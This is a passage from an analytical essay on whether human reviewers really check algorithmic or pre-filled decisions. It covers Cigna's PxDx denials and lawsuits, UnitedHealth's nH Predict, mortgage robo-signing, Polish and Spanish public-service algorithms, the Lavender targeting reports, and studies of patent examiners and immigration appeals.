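Van Terheyden appealed. A different Cigna doctor reviewed the case and upheld the denial in April 2022, saying the records did not show a previously documented vitamin D deficiency. It is hard to see how a patient could document one without taking the test. Van Terheyden then used his right to an external review. In late June an outside doctor read the medical record and concluded that the test had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

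The decision by Cigna's second doctor refers to the patient's records, so somebody had presumably looked at them, but the outside reviewer still rejected its conclusion. If the second doctor was applying the same rule as the software, more time would not have helped. To correct a rule, a reviewer has to be free to depart from it, which is one of the conditions the EDPS lists for real oversight.

A single reversal doesn't show how often PxDx was wrong. Van Terheyden was an unusual patient, with the medical training to recognise a weak explanation and the persistence to contest a $350 bill for months.

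### Cigna's defence

Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete". The company said it created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the review never prevents anyone from getting care because it happens after the patient has received the service. When reporters asked whether the system let doctors reject claims without examining them, Cigna called that description "incorrect" and declined to elaborate.

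In its motion to dismiss the California lawsuit, Cigna (2024) argued that PxDx checks whether a member's plan covers a particular treatment, and so finds claims that Cigna has a right to deny. The denial letters name the service, the diagnosis and the coverage policy, and explain how to appeal. The plans require a medical director to determine medical necessity, but they don't prescribe a method, and they state that procedures vary with the type of service. According to Cigna, federal law requires a "full and fair review" only after the patient has contested a denial.

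If a plan excludes a service altogether, a doctor has no need to read the patient's file, because nothing in it can change the answer. Someone with medical knowledge may also have thought hard about the PxDx list before any claim arrived. But medical necessity usually depends on the patient. Medicare and Medicaid, the big public insurance programmes, automatically stop payment on wrongly coded claims but do not use that system to reject claims on medical grounds. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admits having used PxDx for "high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments" and to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. It denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". A list may be too simple to be called one, but that simplicity makes the lack of human judgement matter more.

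The point about faster payment is hard to assess because nobody has published how many claims PxDx approves. PxDx may have sped up payment of claims that once waited for a manual review, but it can't have done so for the nerve test, which Cigna had been paying for without any review. Howrigon similarly objected that Cigna had been paying these claims and then stopped.

Cigna's lawyers also maintained that PxDx lets medical directors review claims and either approve or deny them. That is hard to reconcile with Muney's statement that no doctor or nurse reviewed the cases, and Cigna relies on Muney in the same motion to explain the system's purpose.

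Former insiders disagreed about whether the arrangement was legal. One executive who helped conceive it said that colleagues thought it might fall into a legal grey zone, and that Cigna's legal department approved it. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that medical directors who were truly rubber-stamping the software's output would have difficulty complying with state law. The regulator was responding to a reporter's description and had not reached a finding about Cigna.

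### How far to trust the 1.2 seconds

The figure comes from internal documents that the two news organisations reviewed. ProPublica doesn't explain how Cigna calculated the average. It could have used time stamps or divided total hours by the number of cases. The case counts come from a spreadsheet column headed "PxDx", and former Cigna doctors, not the company, said these were denials. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

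The lawsuit doesn't independently confirm the average of 1.2 seconds, because the plaintiffs' *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) takes it from the article. Cigna hasn't offered a different figure. Its answer denies the whole paragraph containing the average, but that paragraph also alleges that doctors never opened patient files, so it's unclear exactly what Cigna disputes. The best support is the former doctor's recollection of 50 claims in 10 seconds, which is six times faster than the average. The two figures are compatible if the average includes time spent opening and loading batches. It seems reasonable to believe that the typical review took a few seconds at most, but not to rely heavily on the exact average.

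An average can also hide exceptions. If doctors spent 0.2 seconds on 99% of the claims, they could have spent 100 seconds on each of the remaining 3,000 and still averaged 1.2. The spreadsheet apparently counts only denials, so it would not show claims that a doctor pulled from the queue and approved. Nobody outside the company can calculate an override rate from the published numbers.

The speed of the reviews is weak evidence of how many denials were wrong. If the list gave the wrong answer for 1% of the flagged claims, Cigna wrongly denied about 3,000 of them in two months. If it was wrong for 20%, the number was about 60,000. The published records are consistent with either figure. They are good evidence, though, that the doctors caught almost none of the errors, because doctors can't find errors in files they don't open.

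### What a judge made of the button

Six patients brought *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* and want to make it a class action for everyone in the same position. In March 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on Cigna's request to dismiss the case in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). At this stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law, so most of the order is not a finding about what Cigna did.

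The exception concerns three plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named. A Cigna medical officer said in a sworn statement that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and that the company had sent none for these three people's claims. The plaintiffs suspected that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx, but they offered no evidence. The judge found it beyond genuine dispute that Cigna had not used PxDx to review their claims.

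The patients made two claims under ERISA, the federal law on employers' benefit plans. They sought the benefits that Cigna had denied them, and they alleged that Cigna had breached its fiduciary duty, the duty to run a plan according to its terms and in its members' interests. They also made a claim under California's law on unfair business practices.

| Plaintiff | Did PxDx review the claim? | Denied benefits | Fiduciary duty | California law |
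|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kisting-Leung | No, the judge found | Dismissed | Dismissed | Dismissed |
| Thornhill | No, the judge found | Dismissed | Dismissed | Dismissed |
| Bredlow | No, the judge found | Dismissed | Dismissed | Dismissed |
| Dababneh | Yes, she alleges, citing her denial letter | Dismissed | Survived | Survived |
| Rentsch | Yes, Cigna later admitted for some drug tests | Dismissed | Survived | Dismissed as too late |
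| Abbas | Yes, Cigna later admitted for some services | Dismissed | Survived | Not part of this claim |

The claim for benefits failed for every plaintiff because none had identified the plan language that entitled them to the treatment. The fiduciary duty claim could survive without that language because it concerns how Cigna made the decision. The plans required a medical director to determine medical necessity, and Cigna argued that it had met this requirement because doctors used PxDx to deny claims. The judge rejected this reading, even assuming that Cigna had broad discretion to interpret the plans. He held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" was contrary to the plan's plain language.

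The judge took the same view of the California claim, which relies on a state rule that only a qualified professional may refuse a request as medically unnecessary. If doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each request, he reasoned, they could not even have overseen the algorithm. Cigna also argued that federal law displaced the state claim. The judge disagreed, partly because the California rule changes what insurers can sell. Customers there cannot get a lower premium by agreeing to let someone or something other than a licensed professional make the decision.

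The surviving part of the case therefore concerns the sign-off itself. The plaintiffs could win an order changing how Cigna handles claims without proving that it owed any of them money. They would still have to prove that PxDx works as they allege, and Cigna denies that it broke the law or the terms of its plans.

By late August 2026, only Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch remained as plaintiffs. In a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that lawyers had begun questioning its witnesses under oath. The two sides are sharing witnesses and document searches with *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, a class action in Connecticut that is also about PxDx. They proposed that the plaintiffs apply for class status by 29 October 2026, with the last brief due in March 2027. The court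 had earlier scheduled a trial for 30 November 2027.

### Four minutes with the file open

PxDx handles small bills after treatment. Cigna's medical directors also decide on prior authorisation, in which the insurer agrees or refuses to cover care before the patient receives it. For these requests a doctor does get a file, and a wrong denial can delay or prevent treatment. In 2024 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published the account of Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director who had done this work for many years. She described a productivity system that allowed an average of about four minutes per request.

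Nurses prepared the cases, and Day said their files increasingly contained mistakes that could lead to wrongful denials. She looked up guidelines and went through the medical records, so she closed fewer cases than many colleagues. She said her managers warned her in late 2020 that she could lose her job if she didn't speed up. A doctor who agreed with a nurse's recommendation to deny could paste in the nurse's wording and go on to the next case. Cigna replied that it does not allow its doctors to rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation and expects thorough, independent reviews.

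Day's account comes from one former employee in conflict with her managers. Because the target was an average, doctors could spend longer on some reviews if they spent less on others. Four minutes is also 200 times as long as 1.2 seconds, and enough to settle a simple request. But at that pace a doctor reviews 120 cases in an eight-hour day, and finding the relevant page could take two of the four minutes.

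Day's situation also differed from that of the doctors who signed PxDx batches. She wanted to read for longer than the target allowed, so she would have checked more with a lower caseload. For a less stubborn doctor, the prepared wording made denial the quickest way to meet the target.

### UnitedHealth and the predicted discharge date

In the lawsuit *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, patients with Medicare Advantage plans, or their estates, allege that UnitedHealth, the parent company of UnitedHealthcare, used a program called nH Predict in place of doctors to cut off payment for care after a hospital stay. Private insurers provide Medicare benefits through these plans. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses the program for patients in skilled nursing facilities, which provide daily nursing or rehabilitation. According to Becker's, UnitedHealth renamed the subsidiary Home & Community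 Care in 2024.

According to the plaintiffs, nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need to stay, and naviHealth told employees to keep actual stays within 1% of the estimate. The health news site STAT had reported such a target in 2023, citing internal documents. The plaintiffs also allege that employees who deviated from the estimates risked discipline or dismissal. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to each patient, it would leave almost no room for judgement. If it applied to an employee's average over many patients, one patient could stay longer than predicted only if others left earlier than predicted.

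UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. Its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the program as a tool that helps patients and care teams plan for future needs. About 2,000 care coordinators, all nurses, therapists or other licensed professionals, work with patients and facilities. They may approve coverage but not deny it. A coordinator who can't establish that care is medically necessary refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who individually reviews the clinical information. New medical directors train for eight to twelve weeks.

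In principle this is a much better design than PxDx, because a doctor with a file makes every denial. The alleged target would affect an earlier stage, when coordinators refer cases to the doctor. A coordinator whose appraisal depended on the predicted date would have a reason to refer patients who stayed beyond it, so this pressure would influence which cases the doctor saw. Whether the doctors corrected for it depends on how many referrals each received, how long they spent on them, and what their own appraisals rewarded. None of that is public, and the organisation chart alone can't show whether the doctors' reviews are real.

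In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over some of the missing evidence. An earlier ruling had allowed the plaintiffs to pursue claims for breach of contract, based on UnitedHealth's statement that clinical staff and physicians would make its decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to produce records since November 2017 on the evaluation, pay and discipline of post-acute care coordinators, including the medical directors who make recommendations about such care. The judge refused a request for the disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees. UnitedHealth must also produce documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, but not the source code.

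UnitedHealth began using nH Predict in July 2019 and objected to producing older records. The judge reasoned that changes in incentives, discipline and denials after the tool's introduction were directly relevant. If appraisals began to penalise departures from the prediction in 2019, that would be good evidence for the plaintiffs' theory, which would look much weaker if appraisals never mentioned the prediction.

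In the same order, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which reported that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it started using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is consistent with the allegation, but it could also have occurred if UnitedHealth had hired a contractor to apply Medicare's rules more strictly and doctors had made each decision. The judge did not decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, leaving that for later in the case.

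That question was still undecided in September 2026. UnitedHealth had asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has accepted. The patients' filing, *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), objected that the deadline for such changes had passed more than a year earlier. The magistrate judge allowed the change on 1 September and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026).

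## Records from foreclosures, public services and the military

More than a decade before Cigna's doctors signed PxDx denials in batches, employees of the largest US mortgage companies signed court documents in much the same way. Many of them later described the practice under oath, so the public record of it is in some respects better than the record of Cigna's denials.

In 23 US states and jurisdictions, a lender generally has to go to court to take the home of a borrower who has stopped paying. The servicer, the company that collects the payments, files an affidavit swearing that it holds the mortgage and that the borrower is behind. Judges routinely decided such cases on the documents alone, so the affidavit served as the testimony. No algorithm chose the borrowers. The signer was given a finished affidavit with the figures filled in and had a duty to know that it was true. Signing without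 checking became known as robo-signing.

### Four hundred documents a day

Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer in Maine, was defending a homeowner for free when he noticed that Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of the lender GMAC, had signed several of the documents. Cox questioned Stephan, which helped halt foreclosures in 23 states, according to ABA Journal's *How 2 Pro Bono Lawyers Uncovered Robo Signer Halting Foreclosures in 23*.

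Stephan led a team of 14 people. In the *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), he said that outside lawyers uploaded each affidavit with the figures already in it. His staff printed it and stamped his name on it, but did not verify it. He compared the balance, interest, late charges and escrow with GMAC's computer system, looked at the borrower's name and any due date, and signed. He did not read every paragraph or check that the exhibits were attached. A notary later certified his signature, although he had not signed in the notary's presence.

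He estimated that he received about 400 documents a day, or 6,000 to 8,000 a month, and accepted that the monthly figure might earlier have been 10,000. He also said that he took five to ten minutes on an affidavit for summary judgment, which a judge can use to decide a case without a trial. At five minutes each, 400 documents would take 33 hours. Some were simpler papers, such as mortgage assignments, so he may have spent longer on the affidavits, but handling 400 documents in an eight-hour day allows an average of 72 seconds each.

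His pay did not depend on how many documents he or his department handled, and he believed he was following company policy. He had never received quality-assurance training. A steady supply of finished documents and an employer that asks only for a signature seem to be enough to produce rubber-stamping, even without a bonus for speed.

Stephan relied on the lawyers to get the documents right. At Bank of America, signers relied on a team in India to verify the figures, though none of the signers could explain how the team did it. A Chase employee, quoted in ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal*, had no personal knowledge of what she signed but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge". The judge relied on the affidavit. Adding another signature does little good if each person assumes somebody else has read the file.

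### A manager who tried reading

The inspector general of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which insures many mortgages, audited the five largest servicers of those loans. For *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012), auditors interviewed 22 people who signed affidavits. Several held the title "vice president of loan documentation", which gave them no authority except to sign, and one had previously worked in a pizza restaurant and as a bank teller. Some admitted to signing up to 600 documents a day. Most checked only that their own name was typed correctly.

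The signers told senior managers that they couldn't handle the workload. In March 2008, management responded by cutting the time for processing an affidavit from 5–7 days to 1–2 days. Documents arrived by nine in the morning and had to be signed by noon, and an email encouraged signers to set aside 30 minutes for the job. They often had more than 100 affidavits to sign in that window, so 30 minutes would leave less than 18 seconds for each.

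To show how many people the work required, one mid-level manager and her staff then began reading and verifying every affidavit before signing it. She planned to run the study for two weeks. Within days the backlog was so large that senior managers noticed, called the study unauthorised and told her to go back to signing without reading.

This is unusually direct evidence about what caused the rubber-stamping. The staff were willing to check, so indifference can't explain it. They lacked time, and the company refused to give it to them after learning what checking would involve. In terms of Naito's inequality, the manager had measured the reading time a case needs, and her superiors satisfied the inequality by setting that time back to almost nothing. The account comes from the manager herself, in interviews that Wells Fargo's managers and lawyers attended, so she would have had little reason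 to embellish it.

Bank of America set hourly targets for foreclosure documents. The HUD Office of Inspector General's *Bank of America Corporation Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) quotes appraisals that compare an employee's output with a standard of 49 affidavits an hour, or 73 seconds each. The employee's group also printed, stapled and notarised documents, so the standard may not measure reading time. A notary said the bank judged him on whether he notarised 75 to 80 documents an hour. Quality control meant checking that the name and title stamps were straight and legible.

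The bank's shipping logs can be used to check what people remembered. One manager signed 67,908 documents in two years. According to Mortgage News Daily's *OIG Audit*, she estimated that she spent two to three minutes on each document and up to two hours a day on signing. But in July 2010 she signed 8,884, or about 420 per working day. At that rate, two hours a day would have allowed 17 seconds per document, and spending even two minutes on each would have taken 14 hours a day. Like Stephan, she remembered a much more careful review than was possible at that volume, so recollections of review time deserve some suspicion, even when given under oath.

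The companies conceded little in public. Bank of America announced in October 2010 that its own review had found no problems, but that it would resubmit 102,000 affidavits. National Mortgage News' *HUD Audits Detail 'Robo' Behavior on FHA Loans* quoted a spokesman as saying after the audit that it concerned activities from more than a year earlier. Citi, whose employees signed 60 to 200 documents a day, told American Banker for *Government Reports Detail Pressure on Foreclosure Workers* that it had started improving its practices on its own initiative in 2009.

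### Most of the borrowers were behind on their payments

The affidavits were false in at least one respect, because signers swore to personal knowledge they did not have. The debts could still be real. In late 2010 the Federal Reserve and three other regulators examined about 2,800 foreclosure files at 14 servicers. They found that the borrowers were seriously behind on payments and that the servicers generally had the documents to prove their right to foreclose. In the earlier formula, *p* may have been quite low for the most important question, whether the borrower was in default.

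Errors were more common in the amounts owed. Some servicers swore to figures that differed from their own records, typically by less than $500, and nearly half of the differences went against the borrower. American Banker reported that HUD's auditors looked at 36 cases at JPMorgan Chase and found documentation of the debt in only four, three of which had the wrong amount.

The regulators also found a small number of foreclosures that should not have gone ahead. Some of the borrowers had just filed for bankruptcy, had legal protection as members of the armed forces, or were in a trial loan modification. Stephan testified that a loan modification would show up in the computer system he used to check the figures. He didn't know whether the affidavits mentioned modifications, because he looked only for the figures. A reviewer who read the borrower's account in that system might therefore have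 stopped some of the wrongful foreclosures.

The regulators warned that their sample could not give a reliable error rate. They had picked some files because of complaints and others by judgement, and they had not checked each loan's full payment history. They ordered the servicers to hire independent firms for a larger review, which ended early and in dispute. According to *G.A.O. Report Sees Deeper Bank Flaws in Foreclosures*, a few banks had completed less than 2% of their reviews. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bank regulator, put the error rate at 6.5%, but HuffPost reported that a congressman had found a document giving 60% for Bank of America and 21% for PNC Bank. The errors included improper fees and botched loan modifications, so even the 60% rate would not mean that most foreclosures were unjustified.

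According to the OCC's *Report Highlights Status of Independent Foreclosure Review Payment Agreement* (2014), servicers instead agreed to pay $3.9 billion to 4.4 million borrowers. That averages about $890 each. By then it was too late to find out cheaply which borrowers had been harmed and how. Checking the affidavits when they were signed would have produced that information as a by-product.

The five largest servicers had already reached a separate $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states in February 2012. According to the HUD Office of Inspector General's *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews for Five Mortgage* (2012), the settlement required signers to review the evidence of default themselves and to have personal knowledge of what they swore, and it required companies to train them. Affidavits already contained a claim of personal knowledge,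 however, so repeating it as a rule can help only if someone checks compliance and the company hires enough people to review the evidence. The settlement did appoint a monitor to check compliance.

### Job centres in Poland

Unlike the foreclosure signers, who mostly dealt with people they had never met, counsellors in Polish job centres met the unemployed person face to face. This makes a low override rate among the counsellors harder to interpret.

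From 2014 to 2019, a national system sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. According to the internet-policy publication GISWatch, it scored personal data and answers from a computer-based interview from 0 to 8 per item, then assigned the profile from the total. Counsellors had to record the answers to open-sounding questions by choosing from a fixed list. The list for what was keeping the person out of work had 22 options, according to the Berlin research institute HIIG. HIIG reports that 2% of people were placed in profile I, for those who needed little help, 65% in profile II, and 33% in profile III, which gave very limited access to training and job programmes.

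Counsellors could change the result, and did so in 0.58% of cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, a 2015 report by Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. They had to give a reason for changing a profile but not for accepting it. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, notes that the person affected had no right of appeal. In the model of the self-interested reviewer, overruling the machine therefore took effort (*k*), and the chance (*q*) of a missed error coming back to the counsellor was small.

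Drawing on interviews, documents and statistics, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that counsellors were reluctant to override the algorithm even though they were critical of it. They attribute this partly to policy and to how the offices were organised. They also found that counsellors worked around the system without openly overriding it. If a counsellor picks answers that will produce the profile they want, for example, the log records agreement with the algorithm. The 0.58% may therefore understate how often people influenced the result, but it also means that counsellors hardly used the official safeguard.

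It seems very unlikely that the algorithm was right 99.42% of the time. In *Are the algorithms misleading?* (2021), Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska found that the data on unemployed people were unreliable and that the designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to prior assumptions instead of to the results of analysis. They don't give a rate of wrong profiles, but if one profile in ten was wrong, overrides could have corrected at most 5.8% of the errors.

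The government withdrew the system after Poland's constitutional court, the Trybunał Konstytucyjny, unanimously ruled against part of its legal basis. The ruling concerned a procedural defect in the rules on personal data, not whether counsellors had used their power to disagree.

### Police and prisons in Spain

Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. A police officer fills in a questionnaire after speaking to her, the software proposes a risk level, and the level determines how much protection she gets. The non-profit Eticas reported in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) that officers, who could raise the proposed level but not lower it, kept it in 95% of cases.

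The one-way rule makes sense, because it is usually worse to leave a woman unprotected than to protect her unnecessarily. But the 5% override rate therefore includes only cases where an officer thought the risk level was too low. Officers who think it is too high have no way to say so, and their disagreement counts as acceptance. They can raise a level that seems too low, but this commits the police to more work, often for the officer's own colleagues.

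The New York Times reported in 2024 that in a judicial review of 98 killings, VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. This finding is serious, but it doesn't give the system's error rate, because if most women in the system receive those ratings, some of the killings will fall among them even when the ratings are useful. Judging the officers would require knowing how many of the 55 files contained something that should have led them to raise the risk level. A woman may also be too frightened to answer fully, and then rereading the questionnaire would not help.

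Catalonia uses RisCanvi to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. Staff consider its ratings when they decide on matters such as temporary leave, and judges may see them in parole cases. According to a 2021 investigation in the newspaper La Vanguardia, staff disagreed with the algorithm in 3.2% of cases. That is close to the Polish figure, but the Catalan staff know the prisoner and rate many of the risk factors before the software combines them. When they accept the result, they are partly agreeing with their own earlier judgement.

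The same is true of the police officer with the questionnaire, and to a lesser extent of the Polish counsellor. In these three systems, any real assessment may take place before the machine proposes anything, so an override rate cannot measure it. Staff can still rush that work or slant the answers. But neither Spanish figure shows that nobody assessed the cases, and neither is the same kind of evidence as Stephan's 400 documents a day. Blind re-interviews of a sample of cases would be much more informative.

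### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, software that the Israeli army used during the war in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, told Abraham that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that early in the war the army gave broad approval for officers to adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising an attack, mainly to check that the person was male.

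If this account is accurate, the content of the check matters more than its length. Confirming that the target is a man can reveal only one kind of mistake, the software marking a woman. It can't distinguish a militant from a police officer, a relative or someone with a similar name, and spending two minutes on the same check would catch almost nothing more. The Wells Fargo signers did a similarly limited check when they made sure that the affidavit had their own name on it.

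The officers said that a manual check of several hundred cases had put Lavender's accuracy at about 90%, and that the army accepted that rate. They also described pressure from superiors to produce more targets. A reviewer who approved every proposal would usually be right, but would still authorise attacks on many people who were not militants. A person wrongly marked as a militant can't appeal before the attack and may not survive to complain afterwards.

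The army denied the central claims. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the requirements of international law. That rule is compatible with the officers' testimony about what happened in practice, but the army's description of Lavender directly contradicts their account of what it was for.

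The 20-second figure is one officer's description of a routine, not a measurement. The foreclosure cases show that such estimates can be far from the counts. However, Stephan and the Bank of America manager gave estimates that made them look more careful than they were, while this officer's statement was against his or her own interest. The Guardian published the same six officers' accounts on the same day, after Abraham had shared them, so its article is not independent confirmation. Time stamps and records of which intelligence files officers opened could settle much of the dispute, if the army kept them and let an outsider see them.

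### Agreement is weaker evidence than testimony about what people read

In the foreclosure cases, nobody seems to have recorded how often signers refused an affidavit, but this hardly matters because there is other evidence of how they reviewed them. Signers said what they looked at, the number of affidavits they signed limits how long they could have spent on each, and a manager saw what happened when her staff began to read them. For the public services, override rates exist, but most of these other kinds of evidence are missing.

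| Case | Proposal | Pace or override rate | Evidence that nobody checked | Were the proposals right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMAC | Affidavit with figures filled in | About 400 documents a day for one signer | Strong: sworn testimony that he looked at little but the figures | Usually on default, less reliably on amounts, in regulators' sample across 14 servicers |
| Wells Fargo | The same | Up to 600 documents a day | Strong: interviews, emails and the halted reading trial | The same |
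| Bank of America | The same | 8,884 documents in one month for one manager | Strong: sworn testimony and shipping logs | The same, with later error rates in dispute |
| Polish job centres | One of three profiles | 0.58% overridden | Mixed: reluctance to override, but also hidden workarounds | Doubtful, because the method was poor |
| VioGén | Risk level for a victim | About 5% raised, none lowered | Weak: officers question the victim themselves | Unknown overall, with some fatal underestimates |
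| RisCanvi | Risk level for a prisoner | 3.2% disagreement | Weak: staff supply many of the ratings | Unknown from the override rate |
| Lavender | Suspected militant | About 20 seconds per target | Serious but contested: anonymous testimony, which the army denies | About 90%, according to the officers |

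## Studies of what happens when review time changes

The Wells Fargo manager whose staff began reading affidavits was in effect running a crude experiment, in which the people and documents stayed the same and only the time spent on each document changed. Her superiors stopped it within days, before anyone had counted how many affidavits were wrong. Patent offices, courts and clinics have made the same comparison over longer periods, mostly by accident.

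If a reviewer approves 98% of proposals in a minute each, case records alone can't show whether the short reviews caused the approvals or the cases were simple enough to judge in a minute. Comparing fast reviewers with slow ones has the same problem, since an office may give simple files to its fastest people. But if the same reviewers get less time for each case, the kind of case stays the same, and they begin approving a larger share, the lost time is probably the reason.

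In most of these studies a person made the proposal, and only the clinical alerts came from software. A shortage of time should harm the review of human and automated proposals in similar ways, because the reviewer still has to find the evidence in the file and write up any rejection. But reviewers' trust may differ between the two. A patent examiner expects applicants to claim too much, and may read more suspiciously than someone checking software that is nearly always right.

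### Patent examiners lose hours with each promotion

A US patent examiner decides whether an invention is new and non-obvious enough to deserve a patent. The average application gets 19 hours, during which the examiner reads it, searches for prior art (earlier patents and publications that describe all or part of the invention), writes a decision and deals with the applicant's lawyer. The law presumes that applications are valid, so an examiner who can't state a reason for rejecting one has to grant it.

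The Patent Office sets an examiner's hours per application by technical field and pay grade, and each promotion cuts them by roughly 10–15%. An examiner at grade GS-7 has 45.1 hours for an application about artificial intelligence, while one at GS-14 has 23.4. For an application about simple tools, the time falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2.

Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed about 9,000 examiners through these promotions, using more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. They compared each examiner's decisions across grades, so lasting differences between strict and lenient examiners don't affect the results. Supervisors assign applications within a technical group more or less at random, so examiners don't receive better inventions after a promotion.

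| Measure | Average in the data | Change from GS-7 to GS-14 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications granted | 68% | Up 10 to 19 points |
| Share of rejections based on obviousness | 45% | Down about 5 points |
| Share of cited prior art that the examiner found | 55% | Down 2 to 5 points |
| US patents that Europe and Japan also granted | 44% | Down 7 points |

Where the table gives a range, the smaller figure comes from a calculation that separates the effect of promotion from the effect of years on the job.

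Obviousness rejections take patent examiners the most time. An examiner can show that an invention isn't new with one earlier document that covers it, but showing that it is obvious usually requires piecing together several documents and explaining why a skilled person would have combined them. Examiners with fewer hours relied less on obviousness rejections.

The last row is the evidence on validity. The European and Japanese offices apply similar standards and spend more on each application, so their decisions give a rough idea of what a US examiner with more time would have done. If an examiner grants more patents and their average quality falls, the additional patents must be worse than average. This doesn't prove they were invalid, and the comparison covers only inventions whose owners applied in all three places.

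Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the patent office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as much time per application as a GS-7 examiner. They also calculate that savings on later lawsuits would more than cover the extra salaries. Both estimates assume that changing review time across the whole office would have the same effect as the changes that come with individual promotions.

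The main objection is that promotion changes more than review time. Examiners also gain pay and experience, and near the top of the scale they can sign decisions without a superior's approval. An examiner whose work nobody checks may try less hard. In the earlier model of the self-interested reviewer, the cause would be a lower chance of exposure, and more time would do little to fix it.

Frakes and Wasserman give several reasons to attribute the rise in grant rates to shorter review time rather than to looser supervision or higher pay. Grant rates also rise at the lower promotions, which bring no formal change in supervision, and they don't rise when examiners get pay increases within a grade. The timing is even more persuasive. An examiner's grant rate jumps on promotion and then drifts down, and by the ninth year at GS-14 it is more than five percentage points below where it stood on arrival.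 Supervision could explain this pattern only if supervisors relaxed suddenly at each promotion and then slowly tightened up again, but it is what we would expect if examiners gradually learn to work with less time.

They also argue that lazy examiners would have no particular reason to cut back on obviousness rejections. That argument seems weak, because an examiner who wanted to save effort would presumably cut back on the most laborious task first. They concede that supervisors may have informally become less strict at every promotion, in which case the numbers would still be correct but would mean something different. Still, a shortage of time is the simplest explanation for the whole pattern.

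Even the most senior of these examiners had ten hours to review an application for a simple tool, and they still rejected many applications, so they were not rubber-stamping. But they missed the rejections that needed the longest search. Review can therefore get worse long before it takes only seconds, and an auditor who looked only for impossibly fast approvals would not detect the decline.

### Immigration appeals after 2002

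The Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the US Justice Department, reviews the rulings of immigration judges, including orders to deport people. New appeals nearly doubled from 14,233 in fiscal 1994 to 28,146 in fiscal 1998. The Department of Justice (1999) responded by letting a single board member uphold the result without writing an opinion in cases where the judge had plainly been right.

In February 2002 Attorney General John Ashcroft promised to clear a backlog of about 56,000 cases at the Board of Immigration Appeals. The next month, as Huang recounts in *Lightened Scrutiny* (2011), the board's chair extended the streamlined process to all asylum and deportation appeals. Members, who had usually decided cases in panels of three, now mostly decided them alone. Staff attorneys assessed the evidence and drafted a ruling, so a member often had only to approve a finished proposal.

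Two board members each signed more than 50 decisions on 31 October 2002, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Speedier Rate of Deportation Rulings Assailed*. That is less than 11 minutes per case in a nine-hour day without a break. The Justice Department objected that decisions carry the date the board mailed them, which may not be the date the member decided them. Board members privately acknowledged that some of them were deciding as many as 50 cases a day.

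That was the pace of the fastest members on a busy day. The whole board was completing about 5,200 cases a month, up from 1,800 in 2000. If 16 members had shared those cases equally and decided each one alone, each member would have had about 15 a day, or half an hour per case.

Immigrants began losing far more often. A study summary published by AILA, the American Immigration Lawyers Association, reported that unexplained rulings upholding the judge rose from 10% of all decisions to more than 50%. The share of cases immigrants won fell from one in four before the government proposed the changes to one in ten afterwards. AILA was suing to stop the reform, but the newspaper's own count also shows losses rising, with the board rejecting 59% of appeals in October 2001 and 86% a year later. The two counts start at different levels, perhaps because they use different definitions of a win.

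If the mix of cases stayed the same, AILA's figures mean that 15 people in every 100 lost appeals they would previously have won. But the mix may have changed, since a board clearing a backlog might well start with the weakest appeals. The reform also changed much more than the time available. Ashcroft planned to cut the board from 23 members to 11 and said that productivity would help decide who stayed. Lory Rosenberg, who left the board that October, said the staff attorneys were "rewarded for numbers."

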